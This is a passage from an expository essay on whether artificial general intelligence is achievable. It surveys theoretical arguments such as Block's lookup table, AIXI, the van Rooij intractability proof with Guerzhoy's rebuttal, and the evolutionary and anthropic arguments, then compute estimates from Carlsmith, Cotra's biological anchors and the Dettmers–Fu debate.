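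Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the test results that others cite as evidence of general ability in machines, but they concede that a flawed test does not prove that machines lack this ability. They predict that AI systems will fail if evaluators keep testing them on new material that developers could not have used in training. Evaluators can check this prediction by running the tests, but they could never test a claim about every machine anyone might build.

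## Theoretical arguments about how hard general intelligence is to find

If AGI is possible in principle, then at least one program that a computer could run matches people across most cognitive tasks. To have AGI, people would need to find such a program and have the resources to run it. Theorists have described programs that would work but that nobody could run, and some have argued that a usable program would take too long to find.

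### Block's lookup table

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that converses without reasoning. Its programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour. Each time a judge types something, the machine looks up a conversation that began the same way and types its next line. Block wanted to show that behaving intelligently isn't the same as being intelligent. Judged only on performance, though, the machine would converse as well as a person for an hour.

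The table would be too large to fit in the observable universe. Suppose the judge types 1,200 words in the hour and always has four sensible choices for the next word. The machine's replies add no branches, because it needs only one stored reply to each thing the judge might have typed. That gives 4¹²⁰⁰ conversations, or about 10⁷²², and doubling the length of the test squares the number. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes this trade between memory and calculation, in which a machine with enough memory can reduce its calculating to a minimum.

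Aaronson uses a table like this to answer people who think that no computer could pass Turing's test. He allows a generous 10²⁰ bits for everything two people might exchange before one decides that the other is conscious. A table of all such exchanges is finite, so a computer could in principle use it. If computers can't pass the test, then, the reason isn't that the task is uncomputable. Penrose had already replied to this argument that a computer could equally well contain a list of false theorems, and that it would be absurdly unlikely to hold the right answers by chance. Aaronson objects that this changes the question from whether a machine can do the task to how it does it.

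Anyone who still says that no machine could pass has to argue that passing would take too many resources. Aaronson says they would need to claim that every program that passes requires time, memory or code that grows exponentially with the length of the test, which would make the giant table close to the best possible design. He sees no compelling evidence for this. A brain with about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections can keep up a conversation for hours, and if the brain is an efficient computer, the claim is false. But he thinks nobody could prove the claim with current mathematics even if it were true, since theorists cannot yet prove that P and NP differ.

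In a footnote, Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with a subtler possibility, that an efficient program might exist but finding it might take exponential resources. A computer could then simulate a brain efficiently, but only with a program that people could never write. The human brain is good evidence that a compact design exists. It is weaker evidence against Kalai's suggestion, because we can't tell from a working example how much searching it took to produce.

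### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a more ambitious design, called AIXI, in 2000. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that can learn to act well in any environment a computer could simulate. At each step it takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a numerical reward r. It does not know what environment it is in, so it considers every program q that could be generating its experiences. It gives each one a weight that depends on the program's length in bits, ℓ(q):

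w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over every program q that answers the actions a₁…aₘ with o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

At step k, AIXI chooses the action that leads to the most reward on average up to a final step m, assuming that it will also choose as well as possible later:

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × w

Each maximum is over the actions the agent could take at that step, and each sum is over the observations and rewards that might follow. Simpler explanations get more weight, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit program that fits the same experiences. By construction, no agent earns more reward on average across environments weighted this way.

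No computer can run AIXI. To calculate w exactly, it would have to determine which of infinitely many programs will eventually produce the right output and which will run forever without producing it, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. A computer could raise its estimate of w toward the true value by running more programs for longer, but it could never calculate how far off the estimate still was.

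Hutter also described a version of AIXI that a computer could run, which considers only programs up to l bits long and gives each of them at most t steps. Each decision takes roughly t × 2ˡ steps. If l is 1,000, enough for about 125 characters of code, there are about 10³⁰¹ programs to try. So AIXI itself is impossible even in principle, at least for an ordinary computer, and the limited version is possible in principle but far too slow to use.

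Block's machine exhaustively lists conversations, and Hutter's exhaustively lists explanations, so neither needs insight. They require enormous resources because of this method, and better methods could require less. A proof that AGI is out of reach would have to cover every method. In 2024, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists announced a proof covering every way of learning from human behavior.

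### A proof that learning human behavior is intractable

The proof comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation and that a machine could reproduce it in principle. They dispute the belief that it can therefore be done in practice, and quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "flying pigs are also possible in principle".

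They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations s with behaviors b that people display in them. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method that anyone has invented or ever will. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies:

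Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n), for a situation s drawn from D

Here B is the set of all possible behaviors, Bₛ is the set of human-like behaviors in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a random choice would be human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to exceed it. This margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than an inverse polynomial such as 1/n². If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviors are human-like, n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², a program could meet the standard by behaving like a person 1.01% of the time, compared with 1% for random choice. Dr. Ingenia needs only a small chance of finding such a program, provided that this chance also shrinks no faster than an inverse polynomial.

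Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. To show that it is intractable, they connect it to a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. It is guaranteed that either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to determine which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even though the two cases are so different.

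The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its samples to M, treating each x as a situation and each y as the human response.
3. Test the program that M produces on new samples.
4. Repeat this a polynomial number of times and keep the best program.
5. If the best program clearly beats guessing, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

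In the "chance" case, no program of the permitted size can beat guessing by a clear margin, so the procedure's answer will almost always be right. In the "perfect" case, a good program exists, and at least one of M's many runs will almost certainly find one that beats guessing. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. If NP-hard problems have no efficient solution, as most theorists assume, M cannot exist.

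Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from their proof that claims that AGI is inevitable in the foreseeable future are false, and that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call today's systems "decoys" that seem human-like only because people have not tested them rigorously enough. They also argue that engineers can't avoid this problem by modeling language, reasoning and perception separately, because an efficient way to build and join the parts would be an efficient way to build the whole.

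### Guerzhoy's reply

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the flaw is in step 2. The proof assumes that M can learn from samples of human behavior, but in step 2 M receives samples of something else, which the assumption doesn't cover. To work, the proof needs M to learn from every distribution that a program can efficiently sample. Theorists have known since the 1980s that no method can do this, because some easily computed functions can't be learned efficiently. An engineer who wants to build AGI needs only a method that works on human behavior.

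Van Rooij and colleagues prove that every efficient learning method fails on some distribution, but that distribution may differ from method to method. To rule out AGI by learning, they would have to prove that every efficient method fails on one particular distribution, that of human behavior.

Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing "human behavior" with "labels for photographs". The proof doesn't depend on where the data come from, so it would also show that no efficient method can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, but engineers trained a neural network to classify them in 2012. The proof would even apply to the trivial task of learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

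This objection defeats the theorem as a result about AGI. It also undermines the paper's claim to have found a minimum for the real difficulty of the task. The proof gives Dr. Ingenia perfect data and a very low standard, which makes her problem easier than a real engineer's. But it also requires her method to cope with any distribution, which makes the problem harder, and the paper does not show that her problem is easier overall.

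Majumdar reaches a related result differently. If an agent's score is its average over a mix of tasks, and critics may choose any mix, they can choose one made up entirely of the agent's worst task. The agent's guaranteed score is therefore its score on that task. A system that did 99 tasks perfectly and failed completely at one would have a guaranteed score of zero, and so would a person who failed completely at any one task. He concludes that a coherent claim about AGI has to restrict the range of task mixes. The same applies to a claim that AGI is impossible to learn.

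Worst-case results are often a poor guide to the cases people care about. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts a theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about networks with two hidden units and one output unit. Deciding whether any setting of the weights will classify a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP. Yet engineers routinely train networks with billions of weights. The theorem supports Landgrebe and Smith's point that training may never find the right network, but it doesn't show that training will fail on any particular problem.

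Planning, inference and causal reasoning are often NP-hard in their general form, yet people do them quickly. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) credits van Rooij's earlier work with the explanation that people solve only tractable parts of the general problem, for example those where some feature of the situation stays small. If such shortcuts produce human behavior, that behavior has a great deal of structure that a learning method might exploit. Van Rooij's explanation is therefore a reason to doubt that worst-case hardness applies to learning from people.

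### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy identifies three obstacles to any proof of this kind. He does not claim that human behavior is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable.

A mathematical proof about human behavior requires a mathematical definition of human behavior, and nobody has one. Behavior is varied, but it is too structured to count as almost arbitrary. Chess moves obey the rules of chess, and sentences mostly obey the rules of grammar. Van Rooij has emphasized that the proof covers only distributions that a program can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction is far too weak, since it allows data full of strings that no person would produce.

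A defender might look for human behavior that is provably hard to learn. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can work out the rule from the results. But people can do very little of this in their heads. If they use pen and paper, the rule may be easy to learn from data that include their working, and leaving the working out makes the problem artificial. Neither a machine nor another person can predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key, so failing at this would not disqualify a machine from being an AGI.

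Finally, every learning method has an inductive bias, meaning that it finds some patterns more readily than others. No method is better than any other when averaged over all conceivable problems, but the world doesn't contain all conceivable problems in equal measure. Networks that look for the same local features everywhere in an image learn photographs well because photographs are made of such features. A proof that AGI is unlearnable would have to show that no bias suits human behavior, including biases that nobody has thought of. Guerzhoy allows that people may never find a suitable bias, which would make AGI unachievable by this route because of human ignorance rather than a mathematical limit.

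Even a corrected proof would face a further difficulty, because intractability describes how the computation required grows as n increases without limit but doesn't give the amount required at any particular n. People deal with situations of limited size. Van Rooij and colleagues write that the computation required becomes astronomical at the complexity of real situations, but the theorem doesn't establish where that happens. Aaronson raises a similar doubt about whether it makes sense to extend Turing's test to conversations of any length, given that human conversational capacity is finite.

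In a 2026 article for psychologists, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest repeat that learning from human data cannot realistically scale up to human cognition and that current systems are decoys. They rely on the 2024 proof for this, but that proof is about arbitrary data, and they don't show that it applies to human data.

The proof does count against the extreme view that enough human data would guarantee AGI, whatever the data were like. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that anyone who calls AGI inevitable must have an efficient procedure that provably finds it. That may be a fair standard for the word "inevitable", but a forecaster who gives AGI a 70% chance needs only evidence that the search is likely to succeed. Drug companies, for example, look for new antibiotics without a procedure certain to find one.

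### Turing's Wager

Turing's 1950 paper gave an early example of how hard it is to learn a program from its behavior. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that replied to one sixteen-digit number with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Testing every possible number would take more than 600 million years, and he suggested that even a thousand years of observation would not reveal the rule.

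Later writers named this "Turing's Wager" and turned it into an argument that nobody will produce a detailed mathematical model of the brain in any reasonable time. They reasoned that if no observer can work out a tiny program from its behavior, a brain should be far harder. Turing was instead answering critics who thought that if people's behavior followed fixed laws, someone would have noticed them. His program followed fixed laws that nobody could have discovered by watching it.

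Turing's example and the theorem about arbitrary distributions both establish that some programs are impenetrable. A program that scrambles numbers can give unrelated answers for 1,000 and 1,001, so knowing one answer doesn't help predict the next. But people usually respond to similar situations in similar ways. They have to, because other people need to understand them and children need to learn from them.

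Inferring how a mind works is also a different task from building something that behaves like one. *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025) discusses a 2021 paper by Patricia Rich, van Rooij and others, which argues that inferring cognitive processes from behavior is intractable, and in some cases uncomputable, even with perfect and complete data. This is a serious problem for psychologists, who want to know which process people use, but it matters much less to engineers, who, as Rapaport argued, only need to reproduce what intelligence does. Turing's plan to educate a simple program didn't require anyone to deduce the brain's program either.

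### The evolutionary argument

None of these results sets a minimum on how much search it takes to find general intelligence. The argument from evolution that Chalmers used might set a maximum, because evolution found general intelligence by blind search within the history of one planet.

Evolution is blind, but it isn't a random search, because selection preserves each improvement and the next one doesn't have to start from scratch. Creationists sometimes compare evolution to a tornado that assembles a Boeing 747 in a junkyard. Aaronson replies that the expected number of tornadoes needed grows exponentially with the number of parts, whereas evolution can solve some problems in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. In 1972 Gödel expected a future theorem to show that physical laws, starting from randomly scattered particles, were extremely unlikely to form a human body within geological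 time. Aaronson sees no reason to prefer this hunch to the consensus of biologists, but he admits that theorists are nowhere near calculating whether four billion years is a reasonable time for evolving a brain. Without that calculation, the argument has to rest on the fact that evolution did produce brains in that time.

The most careful analysis is by Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, who distinguish two versions. One treats evolution as a guide to the difficulty of the problem:

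1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not hard for evolution.
3. If that is not hard for evolution, then producing human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

The other version has the same first two steps, but engineers copy evolution's method by breeding and selecting programs on very fast computers. Shulman and Bostrom found that a straightforward simulation of all the relevant nervous systems would need far more computing power than another century of steady hardware improvement would provide. This version therefore works only if engineers can search much more efficiently than evolution did.

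### Why success on Earth proves less than it seems to

Both versions depend on step 2, which is less obvious than it looks. Shulman and Bostrom consider two possibilities: intelligence is easy to evolve and appears on most planets that have life, or it is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In either case, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. Because of this observation selection effect, intelligence on Earth shows that evolution can produce it, but not that evolution usually would.

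The average amount of search needed could then be finite but far larger than one planet's history allows. If evolution needed 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets to succeed once, engineers who copied its method would have to expect 10¹⁰⁰⁰ failures. Kalai's suggestion would then hold in nature, because a compact design would exist but searching for it would be hopeless, and one planet would have found it by luck.

How much people should learn from their own existence is a disputed question in philosophy. Shulman and Bostrom consider two rules:

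- **The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA).** People should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some group, such as all intelligent beings.
- **The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA).** People should also treat their own existence as evidence that many observers exist.

Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates 10 people if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of them learns that their room is among the first ten.

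| | Odds before learning the room number | Odds after learning it |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | heads and tails equally likely | heads 100 times as likely |
| SSA with SIA | tails 100 times as likely | heads and tails equally likely |

Under SSA, everyone would be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% would be if it landed tails. Adding SIA gives tails an initial hundredfold advantage, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms then cancels that advantage.

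The two rules lead to very different views about how easily intelligence evolves. Before considering other evidence, SIA favors easy evolution by 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, because easy evolution would produce 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us. Evidence against it of a trillion trillion to one would make almost no difference. One complication is that if intelligence usually evolved very quickly, few observers would find themselves on a planet where it took 4.5 billion years. But SIA still leaves almost no probability that evolving intelligence is extremely difficult.

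SIA supports this strong conclusion about biology without any study of organisms. It also has other consequences that many people find hard to accept. For example, anyone who gives any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves has to become certain that they live in one. A forecaster who uses SIA to argue that AGI is achievable should be willing to accept that too. Under SSA alone, with a reference class of intelligent beings, the fact that people evolved is not evidence about whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. The evidence has to come from details of the fossil record that a selection effect could not have guaranteed.

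### Octopuses, crows and the timing of evolution

Every intelligent species will find that intelligence evolved among its own ancestors, but it won't necessarily find that similar abilities evolved in other lineages, as they did on Earth. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later developed large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever after their ancestors separated from ours, about 300 million and 100 million years ago respectively. Evolving a fairly capable brain from a simple nervous system therefore probably did not take extraordinary luck.

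This evidence covers only part of the path to human-level intelligence. All these animals inherited nervous systems from a common ancestor, and the evolution of that first nervous system may have been extremely improbable. Their brains may also work in ways that could never develop into human-level intelligence, much as a chess program can't grow into a general problem solver. No other lineage has reached the human level, but this is hard to interpret because the first species to get there may prevent others from following.

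Timing provides more evidence, some of it against the view that intelligence evolves easily. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took much of Earth's habitable lifetime to appear, roughly 4 billion years out of 5.5 billion. The speed of evolution has no obvious connection to the life of the Sun, so the typical time needed for intelligence to evolve could be vastly shorter or vastly longer than Earth's habitable lifetime. If it were vastly shorter, people should have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer, and that most planets like Earth become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves.

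The same reasoning limits the number of improbable steps. A step is "hard" if it would take longer on average than the whole habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson compares such steps to locks that someone has to pick one after another within an hour. If we see only the successful attempts, the hard locks all seem to have taken about the same time. A lock that would normally take a million years looks the same as one that would take ten hours, because both happened to open quickly in every successful attempt.

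The chance of getting through n hard steps by time t is proportional to tⁿ. If intelligence appeared after 4.4 billion of 5.5 billion habitable years, it used 80% of the time available. Among planets where it appears at all, the share on which it appears at least that early is 0.8ⁿ:

| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish this early |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
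| 20 | 1.2% |
| 100 | about 2 in 10 billion |

If evolving intelligence had required hundreds of hard steps, it would almost always have taken nearly all the available time, so Earth's history makes that many steps very unlikely. By the same model, the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor probably include no more than one hard step, so the change from an ape's brain to a human one was probably not a long series of lucky accidents.

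The model limits how many hard steps there were but not how hard each one was. A single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would fit the evidence. The implications for AGI depend on where such a step occurred. If it was the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers can ignore it, because they don't need living cells to make a computer. If it was the design of the neuron, they might have to repeat it, though they could also copy the result. Shulman and Bostrom mention another case that the model can't detect. Most planets might quickly evolve a kind of nervous system that can never support human-level intelligence, and it might then crowd out better designs. Earth would have avoided this by luck, but its timeline would look normal.

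Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports step 2 and that SSA perhaps supports it moderately. The selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument, but the argument still makes extreme difficulty less likely, especially in the stages after nervous systems appeared, which are most relevant to designing an AI.

Step 3 still has to connect how hard intelligence was for evolution to find with how hard it would be for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this requires independent reasons for confidence in engineers, and that someone with enough of that confidence would not need the evolutionary argument. Engineers can select for intelligence directly and avoid repeating known failures. Natural selection favored survival and reproduction, and often worked against intelligence, since large brains consume energy and take time to mature. Much of the selection was for other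 traits, such as resistance to parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. But evolution tested its designs in a realistic physical world, which engineers would have to simulate or replace with something simpler. Shulman and Bostrom expected engineers to need far less computation than evolution, but could not tell whether the reduction would be a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

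## Estimates of the computing power, energy and money required

The theoretical arguments do not establish how much computing power an AGI would need. The human brain, which shows that general intelligence is physically possible, also offers a way to estimate this, because it is a physical system of known size that runs on about 20 watts and matures in a few decades. If researchers can work out how much computation would match what a brain does, they can compare that amount with the capacity of real computers.

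The number is an amount of compute, or calculation, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on two numbers. They measure a computer's speed in FLOP per second and the size of a training run in total FLOP.

### From a brain to a number

The best-known estimate is from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts. His main method was to estimate the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to perform its tasks. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), and each receives 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If modeling the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is between 10¹³ FLOP per second (10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1) and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (10¹⁵ × 1 × 100).

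Carlsmith checked this range in other ways. One was to estimate the computing power of existing programs that partly imitate a brain region, such as the visual cortex, and scale it up to the whole brain. Another used Landauer's principle, a physical limit under which erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each FLOP corresponds to at least one erased bit, the brain cannot do the equivalent of more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second.

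Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He warned that the science was far from settled and that his choice of experts may have favored low figures. He was estimating how much would be enough, so a more efficient design might need less.

A single chip can now reach Carlsmith's central estimate. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip since 2022, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at low precision. But it doesn't have enough memory to hold a detailed model of a brain. Carlsmith cites a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its connections, 125,000 times the memory of an H100. Izhikevich had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step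 instead of storing it.

Creating a system also takes far more compute than using it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. For a brain, the nearest thing to training is growing up, which takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Developers have trained models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimate for a human upbringing, since at least 2022, when Google's language model PaLM used about 2.5 × 10²⁴. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the industry, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times that estimate. Developers rarely publish these figures any more, and the largest runs of 2026 were probably bigger. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, puts them at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch also estimates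 that a data center Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips. That is 1.4 × 10²¹ low-precision operations a second, more than Carlsmith thought a brain was likely to require. At full speed, the data center would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 minutes.

If compute had been the only thing missing, PaLM would have been an AGI. It was not, so either the estimate is too low or PaLM's developers used compute much less efficiently than a growing brain does. The estimate could easily be too low. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the total is 10²⁶ FLOP, which developers have also passed. But if it performs 10²¹ FLOP per second, the total is 10³⁰ FLOP, or 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

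The evidence that language models learn less efficiently than people is stronger. Someone who heard one word every second would have heard a billion words by the age of 32, whereas developers train language models on trillions. A baby also starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and the estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP leaves out the computation needed to reproduce that process. Passing 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, but it does weaken the argument that AGI is unachievable in practice because nobody could ever afford as much computation as a brain performs.

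### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used his estimate to forecast when developers would be able to afford the compute to train a "transformative model". Copies of such a model would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition is based on impact, so it differs from that of AGI, though a system that matched people at most cognitive tasks would probably qualify.

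Cotra did not know how much compute such a model would need, so she used six reference points from biology, which she called anchors. Epoch AI summarizes them as follows. The last column shows the calculated time New Carlisle would take at full speed, which real training runs never reach.

| Anchor | What sets the amount | Median FLOP | Weight | Time at New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 84 days |
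| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% | 2,300 years |
| Genome | A model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% | 23,000 years |
| Medium horizon | As above, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 690,000 years |
| Long horizon | As above, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% | 230 million years |
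| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2.3 trillion years |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% probability to the possibility that all six anchors were much too low. Her lifetime figure is 10,000 times the result of the simple calculation, partly because human-made things are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The horizon in the three network anchors is how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. This is immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but it might take years for one that plans a company's strategy, and each lesson then requires far more compute. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

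The evolution anchor treats natural selection as a search program. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures with neurons were alive at any time, each doing about as much calculation as a roundworm, which has 302 neurons and might perform the equivalent of 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over a billion years, or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, that gives 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, close to her median.

She meant this as a rough upper limit. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* argues that if compute is the main obstacle, and AI labs are not much worse than nature at turning compute into intelligence, the labs will succeed by the time they have as much compute as nature used. Engineers should need less compute than nature did because they have foresight.

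The limit is only rough, because evolution may have been lucky on Earth. The figure also leaves out the computing power needed to simulate the creatures' environment, which could be more than the creatures themselves require.

### What happened to the forecast

Cotra turned the anchors into dates by projecting how fast chips would get cheaper, how much developers would spend and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the compute needed. She put the chance of a transformative model at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

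*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published by Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, compares Cotra's growth forecasts with what has happened since. She had expected effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold, an error that compounds to about 230-fold over five years. She was nearly right about spending and chip prices, but she had assumed algorithms would improve about 30% a year and they improved about 200%. Her main source on algorithmic progress was a single paper on image classifiers, and she wrote in the report that she had spent less time on this component than on any other. When John Crox put the observed rates into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, the estimated date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

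A rough calculation shows why growth matters so much. If algorithms improve threefold a year for six years, Cotra's medium-horizon requirement falls from 3 × 10³⁴ to about 4 × 10³¹ FLOP, some 30,000 times the largest training runs of 2026. If the largest runs grow 10.7-fold a year, they would reach that level in a little over four years and the evolution anchor, which is millions of times higher, in about eleven. At Cotra's rate of 3.6-fold a year, they would take about eight and twenty years. Cotra capped how far algorithms could improve, so her model would not give exactly these numbers. As long as growth continues, the choice between an anchor based on evolution and one based on a single human mind changes the date less than one might expect.

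Critics disagree about whether the anchors were useful. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that averaging several estimates helps only if each is relevant to what is being estimated, and that a total of computation done almost entirely by worms is not. This objection is serious for a central estimate but less serious for an upper limit, since counting too many worms only makes the limit too high. The same reply points out that Cotra's model did not account for reasoning models, which improve by computing for longer when they answer a question. The blogger Nostalgebraist had earlier complained that the forecast was mostly an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper.

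### Dettmers's argument that AGI will not happen

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, denies that assumption. He is known for methods that let large models run on cheap hardware. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he complains that people discuss AGI as a philosophical idea when "computation is physical."

Dettmers's argument begins with the resources needed to move data. A processor has to bring numbers together before it can combine them. Combining them takes fewer resources as transistors shrink, but Dettmers says the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. A chip's small, fast memory and its larger, slower memory use the same technology, and the larger one is slower because it is farther away. Designers now give most of a chip's area to memory. Dettmers writes that they could easily build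 a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations a second, but could not supply it with data fast enough to use that speed. He thinks the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is already close to the best that is physically possible.

He then argues that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. Suppose a model gains 10 points on some scale each time its developer uses ten times as much compute. A 30-point gain then takes 1,000 times as much compute. While chips were improving exponentially, developers got much of that increase without spending more. Without better chips, each 10-point gain multiplies the cost of a training run by ten, from $1 billion to $10 billion, then $100 billion, then $1 trillion, which is about 3% of what the United States produces in a year.

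Dettmers believes this has already begun. He says graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculation, stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from features manufacturers could add only once, such as faster memory and arithmetic with 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. He expected that improvements in how engineers connect chips would run out in 2026 or 2027, and that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

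He defines AGI as AI that can do everything a person can, including physical work. He doubts that robots will do that work affordably, because data from the physical world are expensive to collect. Someone could accept this argument and still expect a machine to match people at cognitive tasks.

The argument about chips does apply to cognitive tasks, but a limit on compute rules out AGI only if AGI needs more than the limit allows, and Dettmers never estimates how much it needs. The brain also has to move signals around, and it runs on 20 watts, which suggests that AGI is possible within physical limits. A comment in an earlier forum discussion, *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, makes this point about energy, saying that nature "trains" a very intelligent person on at most 3 megawatt-hours. New Carlisle, which has a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, can use that much in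 ten seconds.

Dettmers argues that human intelligence has reached a biological limit because a pregnant woman could not supply the energy for a larger brain. If he is right, that bears on whether anything could greatly surpass people, but an AGI only has to equal them.

### Fu's reply about unused capacity

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, answered within days in a post called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He also works at Together AI, whose *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his main points. Leading training runs use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical computing capacity, and the share is often below 10% when models answer users. Fu thinks engineers can recover much of the unused capacity by designing software and hardware together. He adds that current models don't yet reflect the newest hardware, since developers trained them on older chips and the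 largest new clusters had yet to produce any models.

On Fu's figures, raising efficiency from 20% to 100% would multiply useful compute by five. According to Epoch, the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so this gain would equal about one year of growth. The possible gain is larger for answering users, perhaps twentyfold if efficiency there is 5%.

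Dettmers and Fu are partly describing the same fact. Chips stand idle largely because data do not reach them in time, which is Dettmers's complaint about memory. The two disagree about how much of this idle time engineers can remove. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, a chip analyst, takes Fu's side and argues that doubling efficiency in several places at once can combine into a hundredfold gain, though Sequoia is a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

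Dettmers thinks AI is useful. He wrote in January 2026 that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), which featured him and Fu that month, describes both as enthusiastic users.

### Dettmers's predictions a year later

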